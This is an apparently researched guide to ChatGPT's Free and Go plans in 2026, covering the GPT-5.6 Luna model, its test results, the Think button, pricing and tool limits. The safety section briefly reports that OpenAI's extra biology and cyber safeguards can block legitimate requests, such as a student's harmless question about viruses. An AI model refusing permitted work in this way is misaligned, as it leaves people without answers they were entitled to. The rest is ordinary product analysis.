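An AI model with web access checked the answers and measured both the share with at least one error and the share of individual claims that were wrong. The first measure can fall just because a model writes shorter answers, which have fewer claims to get wrong. In one of OpenAI's health tests, Luna's answers were about 18% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. OpenAI does not give separate reductions for the two measures in the text, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from brevity.

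### Health questions

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, gives a model points for meeting a list of criteria. Long answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. The adjusted scores are out of 100.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
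| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

OpenAI concluded that Luna improved on every test "despite its smaller size", which is true of the adjusted scores. Before the adjustment, Luna scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on the main test, 50.7 against 50.9, and the two tied on Consensus. So Luna's answers on the main test were about as good as the old model's but shorter. Luna scored higher on Hard and Professional even without the adjustment.

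Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, has the largest gap between Luna and Sol, at about ten points. A nurse using a Free account for work would lose more by not having Sol than someone asking how long a cold lasts.

### Luna and the mini model

Free users who often reached the old cap got many of their replies from the fallback model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini. OpenAI did not publish a comparison between that model and Luna, and its August system card does not cover Instant Mini.

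Luna was very probably better than the mini model that OpenAI switched people to once they had used up their GPT-5.5 Instant messages. The mini would make little sense as a substitute if it gave better answers than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Luna made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. Heavy users should therefore have gained more from the August update than people who never reached the cap, though how much more is unknown.

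OpenAI tells developers that Luna roughly corresponds to "nano" in earlier GPT-5 families, the size below mini, and its price is almost the same as that of GPT-5.4 nano. OpenAI therefore moved free users to a smaller class of model and still got better test results, because the model was newer.

OpenAI has made stronger claims for Luna as a tool for professional work. At the July launch, it reported that Luna nearly matched GPT-5.5's peak performance at less than half the estimated cost. Later that month, it said Luna outperformed Fable 5, a model from its rival Anthropic, on a test of professional tasks called Agents' Last Exam. These results are weak evidence of how Luna performs in ordinary chats, because they are for the version OpenAI released in July for developers, Work and Codex. Free and Go users got a separate version in August. The same limitation applies to outside tests of the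 developer version.

There is little independent evidence about the version of Luna in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported that the quality gap between the free and paid tiers was "hard to miss" in the site's own testing, but gave no scores. That supports OpenAI's finding that Sol is better than Luna, but does not show whether Luna is better than GPT-5.5 Instant. Almost all the evidence on that question comes from OpenAI.

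### Safety tests and users under 18

OpenAI also tested whether the models broke its content rules. It used deliberately difficult prompts, turned off ChatGPT's other safeguards and set the models to their lowest level of reasoning. Luna did about as well as the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in most categories, and somewhat better at avoiding gore.

The August system card was OpenAI's first to include separate tests for users under 18. The table shows the percentage of answers that met OpenAI's standards for teenagers.

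| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5 | 85.7 |
| Gore | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| Sexual content | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Self-harm | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The increases for eating disorders and dangerous challenges look large, but OpenAI described the results inconsistently. It claimed gains on age-restricted goods, dangerous challenges and sexual content, then said it had found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. The scores are encouraging but weak evidence that Luna is safer for teenagers.

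Besides the limits on romantic roleplay, OpenAI trained the model to apply stricter rules to teenagers on subjects such as body image and graphic violence. ChatGPT also hides some sensitive content from them, encourages them to take breaks during long sessions and gives parents tools to manage their use. The break reminders partly address The Next Web's concern that nothing would interrupt a very long chat, but a teenager can ignore them. These protections all depend on OpenAI correctly judging that a user may be under 18.

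Luna's weakest safety results came from long simulated conversations designed to draw out bad replies, with another model playing the user. In conversations about self-harm, 91.1% of Luna's messages followed the rules, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna also scored slightly lower on mental health and emotional reliance.

OpenAI said a similar decline in Sol's self-harm score was statistically significant but did not comment on Luna's. It found no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users and said it would keep monitoring. Luna also did better on self-harm than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 83.9%. These results still matter because OpenAI removed the message cap just as it introduced a model that did worse in long conversations.

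OpenAI also treats Luna as highly capable in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it applies extra safeguards to risky requests in those fields. OpenAI says these safeguards can occasionally block legitimate requests, so a student on a Free account might be refused an answer to a harmless question about viruses.

### Why OpenAI could lift the cap

OpenAI said it made the change to widen access. In the announcement, it called the update a step toward "more abundant intelligence" and wrote that "access shapes opportunity". It did not mention costs, competitors or advertising.

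One week earlier, on 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut in Luna's price for developers, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Sol's price did not change, so Luna's output went from a fifth of the price of Sol's to one twenty-fifth.

At the new prices, the 40-message chat described earlier would cost a developer about 9 cents, compared with about 46 cents at the launch prices. Most of the cost is for input, because the model processes the whole conversation again with every new message. The estimate leaves out OpenAI's discount for text the model has already processed. It also uses the prices OpenAI charges developers, and OpenAI has not published what it costs to run Luna in ChatGPT.

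OpenAI attributed the lower prices to greater efficiency. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite some of the low-level code that runs its models, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also used Sol to run experiments that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Willison (2026) highlighted OpenAI's account of how Sol found calculations that the system could do in advance, run in parallel or skip.

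Even if these two gains add up in full, they would reduce costs by about 30%, which explains only part of an 80% price cut. OpenAI also listed other improvements, such as better use of its hardware, without giving figures. It may also have accepted a lower profit on each token. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese models and noted that price cuts often come months after a launch, while this one came after three weeks.

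Advertising could pay for some of the extra use. OpenAI told Free users in December that they may see ads in certain countries, and more messages give it more places to show ads. In January, OpenAI linked ads to fewer usage limits, but it did not repeat this in August and has not published how much its ads earn per message.

The lower running cost is the best-supported explanation. The price cut came just before the announcement, and OpenAI removed the cap only for the cheapest model in the family. Advertising probably made the decision easier, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

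### Whether free users know which model they have

Some critics object that people on the free plan may not realise they are using OpenAI's weakest current model. A similar complaint arose in December 2025, when OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from Free and Go users to a stronger reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggested the company was betting people wouldn't notice.

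The Decoder made a similar argument about Luna in August, under a headline about OpenAI restricting free users to its weakest model. OpenAI contacted the site to object, saying that Luna was a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant and that free users' capabilities had only grown. The Decoder updated its article and accepted that the free plan had improved. But it maintained that free users had no access to OpenAI's best reasoning models and that many don't know this, because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT".

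OpenAI and The Decoder are both right, because OpenAI compared Luna with what free users had before, and The Decoder compared it with what subscribers have now. The August update improved the free plan but widened the gap between plans. In July, GPT-5.5 Instant still handled quick questions on every plan. From August, quick questions went to Sol on Plus and to Luna on Free and Go.

Someone with a Free or Go account who gets a wrong answer about a tax deadline may conclude that ChatGPT is bad at tax, although a colleague who pays for Plus would have received a better answer. The Think button gives Luna more time but does not switch to a larger model.

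The old rules were even less clear to free users, who could start a chat with one model and finish it with a weaker one, possibly without a notice. Since August, GPT-5.6 Luna has answered all their ordinary text messages, and OpenAI names it near the top of its Free plan page. This is more open, but it only helps people who read help pages and know that Luna is smaller than Sol.

### The default from September to December 2026

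GPT-5.6 Luna remained the default model for Free and Go accounts through September. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex on 22 September and also offered them to developers, but did not yet use them in ordinary chats.

On 7 October, OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6 and introduced Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT add diagrams, maps and small tools such as calculators to its answers. According to OpenAI's release notes, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts get GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go accounts get GPT-6 Luna, with their rollout starting a day later. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026) found the same division in OpenAI's main announcement.

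The press reported this correctly. Malinowski (2026) told Polish readers on 8 October that GPT-6 was coming to Free as well as Go, Plus and Pro, in *ChatGPT za darmo zyskał świetną funkcję. GPT-6 i Intelligent UI*. Moon (2026) reported the same in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, and Tom's Guide promised free users the feature that day in the headline of *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers*. These articles show what OpenAI announced, but not that the new model reached every account.

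OpenAI's later pages contradict one another about which Luna the two plans use.

| Date in 2026 | Page | Default on Free and Go |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Release notes | GPT-6 Luna, rolling out from 8 October |
| 31 October | Help page about models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 13 November | Unofficial copy of the pricing page | GPT-6 Luna (Free plan) |
| About 19 November | Help page about models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
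| 2 December | Free plan FAQ | GPT-5.6 Luna (Free plan) |

The help pages may be out of date. On 31 October, about 12 weeks after the planned switch, OpenAI still wrote that GPT-5.6 Luna "is becoming the default model" for Free and Go. OpenAI had clearly not updated everything on the same page, which listed the 100-dollar and 200-dollar Pro plans that include GPT-6 Pro but left out the 500-dollar plan from September.

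But outdated text cannot explain all of the contradiction. On the same page, OpenAI described moving paid users to GPT-6 and then wrote that Free and Go users receive GPT-5.6 Luna, so it must have written at least part of that passage after GPT-6 arrived. It also revised the Free plan FAQ between 26 November and 2 December without changing the model's name. A slow or interrupted rollout, with some accounts on each model, would explain this better.

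OpenAI probably started moving Free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna in October. The announcement and the release notes are consistent on this, and the notes up to 30 October do not mention a delay or reversal. It is uncertain whether the move was complete by early December, and OpenAI still names GPT-5.6 Luna on its most recent Free plan page.

Free users may be able to tell from a reply whether GPT-6 Luna wrote it. Intelligent UI works only with GPT-6, so a working bill splitter inside an ordinary chat would suggest that it did. Quizzes and flashcards are not a reliable sign, because ChatGPT had them before October. A plain text answer doesn't rule out GPT-6, since the model still uses text for simple questions and the older desktop apps don't support Intelligent UI.

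The August test results, including the 62% figure, apply only to GPT-5.6 Luna. Anyone who already has GPT-6 Luna may see fewer errors or different ones.

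## The Think button and the reasoning mode it opens

The Think button gives GPT-5.6 Luna more time to work on a question before it answers, but does not switch the chat to a larger model. Free and Go users had a similar option before August 2026, so the button was less new than some reports suggested.

### The Polish reports

The day after the announcement, Spider's Web's Polish-language article *Darmowy ChatGPT właśnie stał się lepszy. Dostaniesz funkcje premium* ("Free ChatGPT has just got better. You'll get premium features", 2026) described Think as access to a more advanced reasoning mode. It said that only paying users had had the button until then.

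Think uses GPT-5.6 Luna, "not GPT-5.6 Sol", according to OpenAI's October help page. The phrase "more advanced" in the Spider's Web headline is fair if it means that the model reasons for longer, and the article explained that Luna would get more time to analyse the problem. But someone who read only the headline might expect Sol, the model that subscribers use.

Free users could choose a reasoning mode as early as August 2025, although at first only for one message a day, so the claim about paying users is wrong. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI called the button "new" in its announcement and did not mention the older option. In *ChatGPT bez limitów. Darmowa wersja została pozbawiona ograniczeń*, another Polish report from the same day, Tokarz (2026) avoided the mistake by writing only that one click makes ChatGPT analyse a question at a higher level and for longer.

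### What extra reasoning does to an answer

In a quick reply, a model starts writing the answer almost at once. With more reasoning, it writes out intermediate work before answering, most of which the user never sees. It can split the problem into steps, try one approach, check the result and start again if something doesn't fit.

The reasoning mode helps most with questions that have several connected parts. TechRadar's *I tested the new ChatGPT-5.4 mini and nano models* tried an earlier version of the feature on a free account in March 2026, asking for a five-day trip to three European cities for £800 with as little travel time as possible.

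If a bed costs £85 a night and food £40 a day, four nights and five days come to £540. That leaves £260 for four journeys, an average of £65 each: one to the first city, two between cities and one home. If the flight home costs £140, the other three can average only £40, which may mean taking a slow coach for most of a day. The model may then have to replace one of the cities and add everything up again. A quick answer is more likely to name three attractive cities and give a total that doesn't match the individual prices.

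Extra reasoning does not supply missing facts. If Luna has the wrong flight fare, it can do the sums correctly and still plan a trip that costs £900. ChatGPT has to search the web for current prices, and the user should still check them before booking.

The other disadvantage is the wait. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the most powerful reasoning models often take several minutes to answer, and most users don't want to wait that long. Luna is a much smaller model and may well be faster, but OpenAI has not published how long Think takes. The normal reply is usually enough for translating a menu or shortening an email.

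How much Think improves Luna's answers is also unknown. OpenAI gave error figures for Luna in its announcement but did not compare Luna's answers with and without Think.

### Think, the slider and automatic switching

ChatGPT has had three ways to apply more reasoning to a question, and articles about the August update can be confusing because they often mention more than one.

| | Plans | Who decides | Model that does the reasoning |
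|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Free and Go | The user, who turns it on | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Thinking slider | Plus and Pro | The user, who picks a level | GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 |
| Automatic switching under GPT-5.5 | Plus and Pro; probably not Free or Go | ChatGPT, unless the user turned switching off | GPT-5.5 Thinking |

Think has only one setting. Engadget noted in August that free accounts have a single reasoning mode and no slider. According to OpenAI's help page from October, Plus subscribers could choose between Instant, Medium and High, while Pro subscribers also had Extra High and separate Pro models. OpenAI listed Medium and High as not included on Free and Go, and did not say which level Think is closest to.

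Even if Think and Medium took the same time, their answers would not be equally good, because Sol is the larger model. When OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2's thinking time early in 2026, it warned that thinking times are not directly comparable across models and said that it changes the defaults periodically. In January it accidentally shortened one setting, which it did not restore until 4 February. The extra thinking time that Think provides could therefore change without the button changing.

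Automatic switching did not require the user to recognise a hard question. Under GPT-5.5, a subscriber could ask for a comparison of two pension schemes with Instant selected, and ChatGPT could pass the question to the Thinking model. A Free user who asks Luna the same question has to remember to select Think.

When OpenAI ended automatic switching for Free and Go users in December 2025, it said it wanted to "maximize choice". Gizmodo suspected the real reason was cost. The Decoder thought users' impatience was more likely and argued that OpenAI should have taught people why slower answers can be better. These motives are compatible, since the reasoning they don't want to wait for also costs OpenAI money.

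The June 2026 help page makes it less clear whether Free and Go got automatic switching back. OpenAI described the feature there without limiting it to particular plans, and mentioned it again straight after the rules for Go. But OpenAI's pricing page from the same month did not include GPT-5.5 Thinking in the Free plan, so ChatGPT should not have been able to switch Free users to it. The release notes between December and August do not announce the feature's return for Go either.

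Plus and Pro subscribers also lost automatic switching later, on 14 September 2026, according to *ChatGPT Models Explained* (Leviim, 2026), a guide from a company that sells a ChatGPT browser extension. Since then, people on Free, Go, Plus and Pro have all had to ask for more reasoning themselves.

Some Free and Go accounts may have a better version of Think than the one OpenAI released in August. According to Leviim, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Luna, the newer model it began moving these accounts to in October, matches GPT-5.6 Sol at higher reasoning effort. It is uncertain how far this applies to Think, because OpenAI has not published the button's effort level.

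### What Free and Go users had before

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Free users could send one message a day to GPT-5 Thinking, according to the OpenAI document that BGR cited. Plus subscribers could send 200 a week, or about 29 a day. ChatGPT could also switch a Free user's harder questions to the reasoning model automatically, but it is unclear whether those questions counted toward the daily limit.

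After OpenAI ended automatic switching in December, Free and Go users could still select Thinking from the tools menu in the message box. On 18 March 2026, OpenAI moved that option to a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. Engadget's *GPT-5.4 mini brings some of the smarts of OpenAI's latest model* reported that the model came close to the full GPT-5.4 in a few areas. TechRadar called the Thinking option new, although OpenAI had already mentioned it in December. Spider's Web made a similar claim about Think five months later.

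In June, Go subscribers could send up to ten messages every five hours with Thinking turned on, or at most 50 a day. OpenAI published no reasoning allowance for Free users and gave instructions for selecting Thinking only on Go and higher plans. Free users seem to have kept the option, though, because the OpenAI pricing page listed a small reasoning model for them.

That page listed the model as GPT-5 Thinking Mini, not GPT-5.4 mini. It was probably out of date, since it also advertised unlimited GPT-5.3 use to Pro subscribers more than a month after GPT-5.5 Instant became the default. According to Leviim, too, GPT-5.4 mini filled this role until Luna replaced it.

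| Date | Reasoning model on Free and Go | Free allowance | Go allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1 message a day | Not in BGR's report |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | No number published | No number in the release notes |
| June 2026 | Probably GPT-5.4 mini | No number published | 10 messages every 5 hours |
| Since August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna; possibly GPT-6 Luna on some accounts since October | No number published | No number published |

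The clearest change in August was the model used for reasoning. Before the update, selecting Thinking switched a user from GPT-5.5 Instant to a smaller, older-generation model that had more time to work. Now Luna gives both the quick answer and the slower one produced with Think. Users can ask it the same question both ways, which should make it easier to judge whether the extra time was worth it.

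The change of model does not prove that the slower answers improved, because OpenAI did not compare Luna with GPT-5.4 mini in its announcement.

The control also became easier to find on the web, where it moved from a menu to the message box. On phones it is still in the + menu, so mobile users who had already used Thinking would mainly have noticed the new name.

### Whether Think is unlimited

OpenAI has not published a message limit for Think or explicitly promised unlimited use. No users seem to have publicly reported reaching a limit.

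The announcement is unclear about whether messages sent with Think are unlimited. OpenAI offered "unlimited text chats and access to a new Think button" in one sentence, with the same abuse guardrails for both. If a message sent with Think counts as a text chat, it is unlimited. But the word "unlimited" appears only before "text chats", and OpenAI promised only "access" to Think.

In August, Engadget wrote that thinking mode does not count against a separate limit unless the user also asks ChatGPT to process files or use other tools. This is the most direct statement available, but Engadget did not give a source.

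OpenAI's later pages give some support to that account. The June help page listed the Go limit of ten messages directly after the instructions for turning on Thinking. By late October, OpenAI had rewritten those instructions for Think and removed the number. In December, OpenAI's list of Free plan tools with separate limits did not include Think.

The strongest reason for doubt is the layout of the October page. OpenAI promised unlimited everyday text chats under the heading "Instant limits" but mentioned Think under a separate heading about thinking usage. There it warned that users who reach a thinking limit may be moved to another model, and elsewhere on the page it said that these limits depend on the plan. However, the warning comes right after a sentence about Medium, High and Extra High, which Free and Go do not have, so it may not apply to those two plans.

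OpenAI has a weak financial reason to keep some limit on Think. If Think made Luna produce 2,000 extra reasoning tokens, they would cost a developer about a quarter of a cent at the prices OpenAI introduced in July. That is small for one question but would add up if many people left Think on for everything.

Think probably has no fixed message cap in ordinary text chats. Under the August 2025 rules, a student with 12 difficult physics problems to check in one evening could have selected the reasoning model for only one of them on a Free account. On a Go account in June 2026, the student could have used it for ten before having to wait. Now a student on either plan can probably use Think for all 12, provided they type the problems instead of uploading photos.

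Think may have a usage limit that OpenAI has not announced, so anyone who relies on it for regular work should plan for one. Users who reached the limit could probably continue the chat with Luna's ordinary replies.

### Where to find the button

In early December 2026, the control's name and location depended on the device. In a desktop web browser, OpenAI told Free users to select Think in the message box. In the mobile app, they had to open the + menu and select "Think harder".

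OpenAI's earlier instructions varied, as the table shows.

| Version | Page | On the web | On mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Release notes | Available on Free and Go | Not mentioned |
| 8 October | Go help page | Available | "Think" in the + menu |
| Early November | Go help page | Available | "Think harder" in the + menu |
| 26 November | Free plan FAQ | Still "rolling out" | "Think" in the + menu |
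| 2 December | Free plan FAQ | Think in the message box | "Think harder" in the + menu |

The version of 26 November was probably out of date. It said Think was still rolling out on the web, more than three months after OpenAI's release notes had listed the button for both plans. The version also used the old mobile label, which OpenAI had changed on the Go page earlier that month. A slow rollout to Free accounts could explain the first difference, but outdated text is a simpler explanation for both.

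In November, the description of a picture on the Go page still referred to a menu with "Thinking" selected, an even older label from before the August update. A user who sees any of these three labels in the + menu has most likely found the right control.

On the web, the button may also open an offer to upgrade. The announcement showed a window titled "Get smarter answers" that offered Free users a choice between upgrading to Plus and turning on deeper reasoning with Think at no cost.

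On Free and Go, selecting the Think button is more reliable than typing "think harder" into a message. Leviim reports that typing these words has not changed the thinking level on Plus and Pro since September, and OpenAI does not mention typed requests in its instructions for Free and Go.

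## The limits that stayed, and what Go still adds

Images, uploads, data analysis, voice and several other tools kept their own limits after August 2026, and Go has higher limits than Free on some of them. Both plans now have the same text allowance, chat model and Think button, so the $8 a month for Go mostly pays for the higher tool limits.

### How a chat can be unlimited and capped at once

ChatGPT counts the use of these tools separately from ordinary messages. Suppose a parent with a Free account asks 30 questions about stalls, prices and insurance for a school fair. None of them counts toward a limit. She then uploads a PDF of the school's safety rules, which uses one of the three files a day the Free plan allows. Finally, she asks for a poster and requests new versions until ChatGPT tells her she has reached her image limit.

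Only image creation stops. She can still ask Luna in the same chat to write the poster's text or shorten an email to the volunteers. She can also upload another file, because OpenAI lists uploads and image creation as separate limits in its December FAQ and tells users to wait only for the tool whose limit they have reached.

The notice shows when she can create images again. An earlier OpenAI FAQ pictured it with a button for upgrading to Plus, though OpenAI wrote in December that the upgrade options users see may vary. Go also raises the image limit, at less than half the price of Plus, so someone who only wants more images may want to compare both plans before upgrading.

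Upgrading to Plus, Pro or Business also resets any limit a Free user has already reached. OpenAI's answer about this does not mention Go, so someone who hits a limit halfway through making a poster can't be sure that buying Go would clear it at once.

### The limits before and after August

OpenAI publishes few numbers for these tools. On its June pricing page, it mostly used words such as "limited" for Free and "more" for Go. It described Go as everything in Free plus more messages, uploads and images, and a longer memory. It did not promise Go subscribers more data analysis, deep research or Codex, so Go may never have raised those limits.

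The table gives the date of each source in brackets.

| Tool | Free, before the update | Go, before the update | Free, latest | Go, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image creation | Limited and slower (June) | More than Free (June) | Limited, no number (2 December) | Limited, no number (31 October) |
| File and image uploads | Limited (June) | More than Free (June) | 3 files a day (upload help page) | Limited, no number (31 October) |
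| Data analysis | Limited (June) | Nothing listed beyond Free (June) | Limited, no number (2 December) | Limited, no number (31 October) |
| Voice | GPT-Live-1 mini, no time given (8 July) | GPT-Live-1, no time given (8 July) | Limited use of GPT-Live-1.1 Quip (mid-November) | 3 hours of GPT-Live-1.1 Quip in 24 hours (mid-November) |
| Deep research | Limited (June) | Nothing listed beyond Free (June) | Limited, no number (12 August) | No number found |
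| Library storage | No number found | No number found | 512 MB (2 December) | No number found |
| Scheduled tasks | None (June) | Not listed (June) | 3 active tasks (25 August) | No number found |
| Codex | Limited (June); GPT-5.6 Terra from July | Nothing listed beyond Free (June); GPT-5.6 Terra from July | GPT-5.6 Terra, no number (31 October) | GPT-5.6 Terra, no number (31 October) |
| Work | Desktop app only (9 July) | Desktop app only (9 July) | Limited, desktop app only (12 August) | Probably as on Free |

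### Images, uploads and data analysis

Free users get fewer images and wait longer for them, according to OpenAI's June description. On 8 September, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Images 2.5, with sharper details, more precise editing and faster generation, but did not change the limits. It did not say whether a small edit, such as changing the date on a poster, uses as much of the allowance as a new picture.

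Other features create images too. Since 31 August, anyone using ChatGPT on a phone has been able to make sticker packs, and on 1 October OpenAI added a button that shows how a piece of clothing might look on the user. OpenAI did not list a separate limit for either feature in the entries announcing them. They may well draw on the same allowance as other images, in which case using them could leave fewer images for other requests.

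The limit of three uploads a day on Free is one of the few exact figures. OpenAI lists files and images as a single item, so a photo probably counts as a file. A tenant who photographed each page of a ten-page lease separately would then need four days to upload it. Since October, however, the iPhone app's camera has been able to scan several pages into one PDF, which should count as one upload.

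ChatGPT saves uploaded files to the user's Library, and since 7 August users have been able to add them to a new chat on the web without uploading them again. OpenAI did not say whether reusing a file counts against the daily allowance, but it is worth trying before uploading the same document twice.

Go subscribers can upload more files than Free users, but OpenAI has not published how many. In January, it advertised ten times the Free allowance, which would be 30 files a day at Free's current limit of three. That figure is unreliable because OpenAI may have changed either plan's limit since then.

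Go also seems to accept audio files, which Free does not. On 6 October, OpenAI introduced audio uploads for "paid ChatGPT subscriptions", which should include Go. A student could upload a recorded lecture and ask for a transcript or a summary.

Data analysis covers requests such as finding the most expensive month in a spreadsheet of household bills. This probably counts towards two limits, one for uploads and one for analysis, because OpenAI lists them separately. A user who has reached the analysis limit could paste a short column of figures into a message and ask Luna to add them up, but should check the total. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) lists higher data analysis limits as a benefit of paying, but doesn't distinguish Go from Plus.

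### Voice

Voice has the clearest limits of any tool, and it is where Go changed most after August. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, so users can interrupt it. Paying users got it, and Free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini.

Free users previously had a daily preview of voice conversations with the smaller GPT-4o mini, while Plus subscribers used the full GPT-4o with a much higher daily limit, according to AI News' *OpenAI Expands Advanced Voice Mode*.

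OpenAI wrote in its August announcement that limits would still apply to "file uploads, images and other tools", without naming voice. That same day, Engadget listed voice among the features that still had limits, and OpenAI's later help pages confirm this.

On 9 September, OpenAI moved Go subscribers from GPT-Live-1 to GPT-Live-1 mini, a smaller and weaker model, which they could talk to for up to three hours a day. Plus subscribers also got three hours a day, but with GPT-Live-1. OpenAI presented the change as a simplification of its limits. It did not say how long Go subscribers could talk before, so their time may have gone up or down.

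OpenAI replaced both models on 15 October with GPT-Live-1.1 and a mini version called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, which have more natural accents. The allowances below come from the mid-November version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*.

| Plan | Voice model | Time in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | "Limited", no number published |
| Go | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | 3 hours |
| Plus | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |

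Go subscribers therefore get more time with the same voice model as Free users, while Plus subscribers get a larger model but no more time than on Go. Someone who practises spoken Spanish for an hour every evening can rely on getting the full hour with Go. On Free, the conversation might end early, and OpenAI warns that the limit may change.

OpenAI measures voice use over a rolling 24-hour period, so the allowance does not all come back at midnight. A Go subscriber who talks from 8 to 10 a.m. and again from 6 to 7 p.m. has used all three hours. The first two hours should start to become available again at 8 the next morning, and the third at 6 that evening.

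ChatGPT notifies users when they reach the voice limit, and they can continue the same chat by typing. A voice conversation can also end earlier if it reaches the maximum session length or fills the chat's context window. In those cases, users may be able to start another voice conversation.

People who would rather speak than type can also use dictation. It turns a recording into text that the user can edit and send as a normal message, and the reply appears in writing. OpenAI treats dictation as a separate feature from voice, so a dictated question probably counts as everyday text.

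A forgotten voice session is now less likely to waste the allowance. Users can let a conversation continue while their phone is locked, but since 7 August the mobile app has been able to check whether they are still there and end the session if they don't respond.

Live video and screen sharing are separate from these limits. In June, the Free plan did not include video, and in November OpenAI offered both features only to "eligible subscribers", without specifying whether that included Go. Both run on Advanced Voice, an older mode that OpenAI plans to retire for ordinary voice conversations on 11 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes, they will keep using Advanced Voice until GPT-Live can support them.

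### Deep research, storage and scheduled tasks

Deep research looks into a complex question across many sources and produces a report with citations. OpenAI described it as "limited" on Free in June, and Engadget still listed it as limited on 12 August. On 9 September, OpenAI made it available inside Work and Codex, but only on Plus and higher plans. Limits in ordinary chats stayed the same.

OpenAI did not list deep research in its December FAQ, either as a Free feature or as a tool with its own limit. It did not announce the tool's removal in the release notes, so it may have left deep research out of the FAQ because the list is short. Free users who need a long report may want to check that their account has the tool before relying on it.

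The storage limit caps how much users can keep in ChatGPT and is separate from the daily limit on file uploads. OpenAI introduced storage management on all plans around mid-May (OpenAI, 2026). Uploaded files and those ChatGPT creates, such as documents, presentations and images, both count toward storage. Files remain until the user deletes them, except those uploaded in a temporary chat, which ChatGPT does not save to the Library.

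Free users have 512 MB of storage, according to the December FAQ. Engadget and TechRepublic both gave 500 MB in August, which is probably the same limit rounded down. That is enough for about 100 PDFs of 5 MB each, which would take more than a month to upload at three a day, although images ChatGPT creates would fill the space sooner. Users can see and delete their stored files under Storage in the web version's settings.

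OpenAI said in May that storage differs by plan, so Go may have more than Free, but its June pricing page lists no figure. Go subscribers may also need to upload fewer files. On 10 September, OpenAI announced that they could browse Box, Dropbox and SharePoint files in the Library and use them in a chat without uploading them. But a second availability notice in the same entry leaves out Go. That notice closely matches the August one for Google Drive, which covered Plus and higher plans, so OpenAI may have copied it by mistake.

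Scheduled tasks are requests that ChatGPT carries out later, such as a reminder on Friday or a news summary every morning. In June, OpenAI marked them as unavailable on Free and advertised them as a Plus feature. Free users gained them on 25 August, after the August update, and can have up to three active at a time. Each task can run once or repeat at most once a day. ChatGPT uses "flexible scheduling windows" for these tasks, so a summary set for 7 a.m. may not arrive at exactly that time.

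The limit applies to active tasks, so ending one should make room for another. A Free user with a daily weather summary, a weekly meal plan and a passport renewal reminder would have to end one of them to add a fourth. OpenAI did not publish a number for Go in that entry. Free and Go users cannot create tasks that start when something happens in another app, such as a new Gmail message arriving, which requires Plus or a higher plan.

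### Work and Codex

The August update did not change the Work agent or the coding tool Codex, where Free and Go users had been able to use GPT-5.6 Terra since July.

On 31 October, OpenAI still listed Terra in Codex for Free and Go. It had started offering a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, but only to Plus and higher plans.

It is less clear whether Free and Go users kept access to Work. In August, Engadget confirmed that free accounts could still use it only in the desktop app. OpenAI listed models in Work only for Plus and above on its October help page, but also wrote there that existing availability in Work and Codex was unchanged. Free and Go users probably still had Work on the desktop, since OpenAI did not announce its removal in the October release notes.

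OpenAI does not publish how much Work and Codex usage the Free and Go plans include. Engadget reported that free users had "a single weekly limit", shown under Usage in the settings, and that OpenAI had apparently dropped its five-hour window in July. The weekly limit can't apply to every tool, because voice has a 24-hour limit and uploads have a daily one. It most likely applies to Work and Codex, whose usage OpenAI counts separately from chat.

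A Free user who reaches the limit in Codex can still ask Luna to explain an error message in an ordinary chat, where messages to Luna are unlimited. However, Luna is a smaller model than Terra, and the user has to copy the code into the chat.

### Free, Go and Plus compared

The biggest differences are now between Go and Plus. The table shows the three plans in early December 2026, using the latest information for each item. The default models are the least certain entries, because OpenAI's pages conflict over Free and Go, and the Plus default is changing. MacRumors (2026) reported on 23 November that OpenAI was bringing GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary chats.

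| | Free | Go | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month in the US | $0 | $8 | $20 |
| Default chat model | GPT-5.6 Luna; possibly GPT-6 Luna on some accounts | GPT-5.6 Luna; possibly GPT-6 Luna on some accounts | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.2 Sol arriving from late November |
| Reasoning | Think | Think | Slider with Instant, Medium and High |
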